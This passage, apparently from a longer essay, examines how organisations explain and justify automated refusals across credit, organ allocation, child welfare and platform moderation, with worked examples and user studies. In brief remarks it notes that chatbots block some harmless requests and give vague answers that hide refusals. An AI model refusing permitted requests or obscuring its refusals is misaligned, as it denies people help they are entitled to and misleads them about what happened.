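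A delayed notice might sometimes be a fair compromise. X could hide a suspected spammer's posts for a few days while someone reviews the case, then tell him what it did and why. Mekić would have lost some readers for a week but would not have had to go to court to learn the reason. A delayed notice would help Mira much less, because she may run the code the same afternoon.

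## Designing and testing explanations: what the cases share and where they differ

Mekić could not ask X for its reasons until he knew that it had restricted his account. Somebody turned away by software might need to know six things: that a decision was made, what the rule was, which facts about her counted, what value judgement lies behind the rule, how to get a different result, and how to challenge this one. None of the seven cases gives people all six.

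| Case | The decision | The rule | Factors in their own case | The value behind the rule | A way to change the result | A way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor lungs (US) | No notice of missed offers | Yes, with exact weights | Most of the score, but not the rank | Yes, in committee minutes | Rarely | Review board, public comments |
| Child welfare (Allegheny County) | The visit, but not the score | Partly; weights on request | No | Partly | No | No practical way |
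| Credit (US) | Yes | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No | Not required | Correct the data or sue |
| Phone contract (EU) | Yes | In outline, on request | On request | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, with human review |
| Computer files | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | No | Only with extra software | Ask an administrator |
| Chatbot refusals | Usually | In general terms | Unreliable | In general terms | Reword the request | Feedback only |
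| Hidden restrictions (Fable 5 at launch, X) | No | In documents few people read | No | Partly | No | Only after finding out |

Only the lung network publishes both its numbers and its committee's arguments about them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their values, but not how many harmless requests they are willing to block. In European law, the GDPR contains no explicit duty to justify a decision, as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. The AI Act uses the language of accountability but doesn't require a justification either.

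Laws about refusals mostly entitle people to facts about their own case, while organisations that publish their rules tend not to explain individual decisions. Rosa learns that her card use counted against her, but not why the pass mark is 85. A lung patient can look up every weight but can't find out why a particular pair of lungs went to someone else. No technical obstacle prevents a lender or a transplant network from providing both kinds of explanation.

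The cases differ most in what an opponent could do with the information, so the details worth withholding also differ. Spammers and intruders can use it to get round a filter or an access rule, and lenders worry about competitors as well as applicants who game the score. Lung patients can do little with the weights except dispute them.

### What to record before anyone asks

An organisation can explain an old decision, such as CK's score, only from its records. Brandes proposes ten questions that the record of a decision should answer. A reader with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. Brandes argues for each question by leaving out its answer and asking which of these four things the reader could no longer do.

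Suppose a lender refuses Ana a loan because it estimates an 18% chance that she won't repay and its limit is 10%. A record that answers all ten questions could look like this:

| Question | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | Ana applied for $5,000 and said she could repay it |
| Why did it need a decision? | Nobody can know in advance whether she will repay |
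| What material did the lender use? | Her application and her credit file of 3 June |
| Who or what decided? | Version 4 of the scoring model, without a member of staff |
| What was the rule, and how did it apply? | Refuse above 10%; her estimate was 18% |
| What was the result, and how long does it last? | Refused; she can apply again at any time |
| What does the result not show? | That she is dishonest, or that she would probably default |
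| What has to stay true? | The facts in her credit file |
| Can somebody repeat the decision? | Yes, with the stored model and data |
| How can she challenge it? | Send evidence to the review team within 60 days |

The question about what the result does not show is unusual. It is useful because a person who reads only "refused: high risk" may assume that Ana would default, although an 18% risk means she would probably repay.

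Software can check that every field is filled in, but not that the entries are specific or true. Brandes tested this with invented records. In one, a reviewer had settled a disagreement about how to label a product description. Brandes replaced the disagreement with a unanimous vote, and the false record passed every check. In another, a program had made a bad decision by applying a rule for changes made after a medical trial began, although the change in question was made before. This record also passed the checks, but it was more useful than the false one because it honestly included the dates of the change and the start of the trial, so anyone who applied the rule again could find the mistake.

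Real records also show that a completed field may contain little useful information. Among the 25 statements from online platforms that Brandes examined, one had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. Another platform admitted that it had copied a date into a field to make the upload work. None of the 25 statements included information on how to challenge the decision, but the public database has no field for it. EU law requires this information in the notice to the affected user, which Brandes did not see. An organisation that wants reliable records therefore needs people to read a sample and compare it with logs that the decision makers didn't write.

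Brandes's questions cover which rule applied but not why that rule was chosen. Brandes treats a rule's appropriateness as part of the merits of a decision, which a good record need not establish. For a threshold or a weight, the operator should therefore answer an eleventh question: what is this number for, and how did the people who chose it weigh the possible mistakes? Ana's lender might answer, "An unpaid loan costs us nine times what a repaid one earns. We gave no weight to the harm of refusing people who would have repaid." The lender could write this once and cite it in every record.

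Brandes and *Justifiability and AI* differ on when to write such reasons. Brandes draws on US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. *Justifiability and AI* holds that justifications generally come after the fact, and that they should offer good moral reasons rather than report what motivated the decision. A later argument can show that a limit of 10% is defensible, but not why the lender chose it, which an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know. The lender should write down its reasons when it sets the limit, and date any better ones it thinks of afterwards.

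### Justification and challenge as requirements

In 2022 the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued that explaining decision software is not enough to make it legitimate. According to Brandes, they held that its decisions must also be justifiable and open to challenge. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and observes that a person can have a perfect answer to the first but no way to raise the second. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people challenge it more than seeing how the algorithm works.

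According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the GDPR and the Digital Services Act contain no guidelines to help engineers translate their provisions into system requirements. The seven cases suggest some guidelines.

A system's owner should write down the reason for each target, weight and threshold before anyone puts the system into use. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) likewise want explanations to cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system, because people may object to those reasons as well as to the outcome. Requiring written reasons in Allegheny County would have forced somebody to explain why the tool should count juvenile probation when it predicted almost as well without it.

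A review must also be able to reach a different result. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, asks whether a review by an algorithm would produce the same decision. It would if it used the same model and data. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to correct a fact and rerun the model, and to consider facts that the form has no field for. The assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee needed to be able to consider a fact outside the form.

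Challenges to a rule should also go to somebody who can change it. A caseworker can correct Ana's credit file but can't change the limit. Kolářová and Schmude discuss such challenges in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026), and cite Henin and Le Métayer for designs that let people contest the norms as well as the outcomes. The paper also describes a project in which local people helped design software for distributing donated food, and chose how much weight to give aims such as access to food and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere.

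Institutions can also use good explanations as an excuse to leave all the checking to the people affected. Kolářová and Schmude compare this to cookie banners, which are supposed to give people control over their data but which many click without reading. They want institutions to remain responsible for finding errors and bias. Ana can check two facts about herself, but only an auditor can find out whether the model is wrong about thousands of people like her.

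### One refusal, with and without the value judgement

Ana's lender could send her this message:

> We have refused your application for a loan of $5,000. We estimate an 18% chance that you would not repay it, and our limit is 10%. The two facts that raised the estimate most are that you are using 85% of your available credit and that your credit file shows a missed payment in March. If either fact is wrong, or if we have overlooked something important, you can send us evidence within 60 days and a member of staff will reconsider your application. If the facts are right, you could pay down your cards and apply again. If you were using 40% of your available credit and nothing else changed, we would estimate your risk at just under 10%.

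This is already more than US credit law requires. Ana can check the facts and plan her next application, but she can't tell whether 10% is a reasonable limit. The lender could add:

> Our limit is 10% because we lose about nine times as much on an unpaid loan as we earn on a repaid one, so we would expect to lose money by lending above it. We gave no weight to the harm of refusing people who would have repaid, although about 82 in 100 applicants with your estimated risk would repay. Our board set the limit in January and will review it next January. You can send the board your comments at the address below.

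Kolářová and Schmude recommend that justifications be normative, argumentative, challengeable and relational. They mean that a justification should state the values behind a system, include more than one point of view, invite opposition, and suit the relationship between sender and reader. The added paragraph states the lender's aim, mentions the best argument against the limit and says where to object. It also addresses Ana as an applicant, whereas an auditor would want the error rates and the calculation behind the 9 to 1 ratio.

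Ana could use this paragraph to look for a lender that does give weight to wrongful refusals and so has a higher limit.

The figure of 82 may make people angry, which may worry the lender. But if they understand the limit and reject it, the message has worked, and the lender has learned something about its policy. A justification that pleases everybody is more suspicious. Kolářová and Schmude warn that a company can tune its justifications to satisfy readers while hiding the truth about its system, and that people accept reasons more easily when they already agree with them.

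An auditor could also check the figures against the limit. Suppose she finds that the lender loses only four times as much on an unpaid loan as it earns on a repaid one. Under the lender's stated reasoning, the limit should then be 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and Ana should have got the loan.

Not every operator can state its figures like this. A company that blocks dangerous chatbot requests has good reason to keep its threshold secret, but it could still say which kind of mistake it would rather make.

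### Seven things to measure

The lender's message can be "a good explanation" in at least seven different senses, and each needs its own test.

| Measure | Question | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons produce the decision? | Change the stated facts and run the system again |
| Comprehension | Do people understand what happened? | Ask them to predict the decision in a new case |
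| Ability to act | Does following the advice work? | Apply the advice exactly as written and run the system again |
| Ability to spot errors | Do people notice wrong decisions? | Put a false fact into some invented files and see who objects |
| Acceptance of the standard | Do people who understand the rule find it reasonable? | Ask about the rule separately from the result |
| Disclosure risk | Does the explanation help cheats or reveal private data? | Pay people to exploit it |
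| Satisfaction | Do people like the explanation? | Ask them |

An explanation can score high on one measure and low on another. The phone company's message to Lena about earning €400 more was faithful, easy to understand and possible to act on, but it did nothing to help her spot the mistake in her data. Vague chatbot answers scored well on satisfaction but badly on comprehension, because they hid the refusal.

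It makes sense to test faithfulness first, because a false explanation does more harm when people understand and trust it. Companies should also test disclosure risk early, since they can't take back a secret revealed to thousands of customers in a trial. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges the values that software should respect in a circle and places privacy opposite explainability to show that they conflict. For example, showing a refused customer the record of a similar past customer may help her understand the decision but could reveal the other person's accidents or debts.

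Satisfaction and acceptance are easy to confuse. People may dislike a clear explanation because it brings bad news, or like a friendly one without noticing the rule. To measure acceptance, the lender should first check that people understand the limit, then ask both approved and refused applicants whether they accept it, since both groups have an interest in the answer.

### What people want to know and what they understand

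Earlier studies covered some of these measures. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, let people choose what to ask instead of showing them a finished explanation. They recruited 24 people at a job agency and an apartment complex where most residents were retirees. Each participant had to decide whether an organisation should adopt a particular system, either a program that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that monitors the health of older people in care. Participants could ask a researcher questions in two 15-minute rounds.

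Participants who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. This supports explaining a rule's purpose when the stakes of a refusal are high, and perhaps leaving it out when they are low. But nobody in the study had just lost a loan or a benefit, and people in that position may care more about their own case.

The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but they still struggled to find the information they needed and to judge how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on others to understand it for them. Asking people whether they feel well informed is therefore a poor test of comprehension.

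An earlier study by the same team, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), tested comprehension more directly. It used a program that the Austrian employment agency had planned to introduce to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The 30 participants included five job-seekers and five people who worked in employment services. Ten read an explanation, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version. All 30 then had to explain in their own words how the program would treat an invented job-seeker, and why it would rate a similar one higher.

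The researchers looked for six signs of understanding, including the ability to explain the program, apply what they had learned and take a critical perspective. Nobody showed all six, though several participants showed as many as four in one answer. The participants who read the text had the most trouble. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred text.

Everyone could say whether the program's decisions were fair, but people who had trouble understanding the program gave less detailed reasons. One car mechanic, who had read the text, called a classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". An organisation that counted such answers would record his approval but would not learn that he had only partly followed the explanation.

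The study was small and did not represent the general population, but it should worry organisations that send refusals as text. They could add a phone number or a chatbot that answers questions about the decision. If they use a chatbot, another program should calculate the reasons, and the chatbot should only put them into words.

### What people think is fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four ways to explain an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account:

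- how much each factor counted
- how much each factor would have to change
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation

In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 invented decisions and saw only one kind of explanation, or none. In another, 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same person. The kind of explanation mattered mainly in the second experiment, where people could compare them. In the first, differences between the situations obscured its effect. A real applicant normally gets only one explanation, so a lender that lets a panel of customers choose their favourite from several versions could easily overestimate how much the choice will matter.

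The researchers also interviewed 19 people as they read such cases. Some accepted a refusal more readily when they could see what the applicant might do differently. One complained that statistics about women whose accounts had been frozen provided nothing "you can do anything with". Others objected to any judgement based on what similar people had done. Better wording won't satisfy them, because they reject the basis for the decision.

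Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, varied how much people learned about a refused loan. In a pilot with 58 participants, one group saw the applicant's data. A second group also saw which factors mattered most to the model, and a third saw both of these and three changes that would have led to approval. Average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

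| | Data only | With ranked factors | With factors and possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.17 | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Fair procedure | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Fairly informed | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Trustworthy | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

Schoeffer and colleagues urge "utmost caution" because the sample was so small. For example, the difference in procedural fairness became uncertain once they accounted for participants' gender.

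Even if the differences are real, they may not be an improvement. Trust rose by almost a full point, although the same model made the decisions in all three groups. That model classified about 80% of past applications correctly, when approving everybody would have been right for 69%. The explanation may have corrected excessive suspicion, or it may have persuaded people to trust a mediocre model, and the ratings don't show which.

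Participants' comments were more informative. Many objected that the model considered the applicant's gender, and some objected to its use of education or the property's location. They could criticise these parts of the standard because the explanation had disclosed them.

None of these four studies set out to measure whether people can catch a wrong decision. Binns and colleagues say they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. Newer work has started to address these gaps, including Arunkumar V's 2026 tests of whether advice works. But Kolářová and Schmude still list two open questions: which information most helps people challenge a decision, and how to measure the success of a challenge.

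### Choosing between two messages

Appeals provide one such measure. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people a benefit, and 100 of these refusals are wrong. Message A invites everybody to appeal. Message B lists the facts the agency used and explains which mistakes would have changed the result. If the agency tried each message on a group like this, it might find:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
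| Wrongly refused people who appeal (out of 100) | 60 | 50 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal (out of 900) | 300 | 90 |
| Total appeals | 360 | 140 |
| Justified appeals | 17% | 36% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 40 | 50 |

B helps people judge their own case better, since the appeals it produces are twice as likely to be justified. It also spares 210 people a hopeless appeal. But A uncovers ten more wrong refusals, which could otherwise leave ten people without money they are entitled to.

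Suppose reviewers always reach the right result. Choosing A over B then adds 220 reviews and corrects ten more mistakes, or 22 extra reviews per extra correction. If a review costs the agency $50, A is worth paying for if correcting a wrong refusal is valued at more than $1,100. If the agency also counts $30 for the time each person spends on an appeal, that threshold rises to $1,760. B might be the better choice for a small one-off payment, but A is almost certainly better for a disability benefit that somebody lives on for years.

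The answer also depends on how many reviews the agency can manage. If it can review only 140 appeals, chosen at random, it will correct about 23 mistakes with A and all 50 with B. With A, it would need to review at least 300 appeals to correct as many. Reviewers who see five weak appeals for every good one may also become careless. If they overlooked one justified appeal in five, the agency would correct only 48 mistakes with A, even if it reviewed every appeal.

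To run this test, the agency has to know which refusals were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. Reviewers would therefore have to check all the refusals, or a random sample, without knowing who received which message. The agency should also look at who doesn't appeal, because a message that works well on average could still fail people who read poorly or have nobody to help them.

A small trial would make B look better than it is. With 1,000 refusals for each message, the difference between 300 and 90 unjustified appeals is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 60 and 50 justified ones could be. To have a good chance of confirming that A catches more mistakes, the agency would need nearly 4,000 refusals for each message. If it stopped at 1,000 for each, it might conclude that B saves a lot of work with no proven drop in the number of mistakes caught.

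Deciding how many reviews are worth doing to correct one wrong refusal is a value judgement, like the lender's 10% limit, and no trial can settle it. An agency that chooses B to do fewer reviews has decided that correcting one more mistake isn't worth 22 reviews, and it could publish that figure with its reasons.
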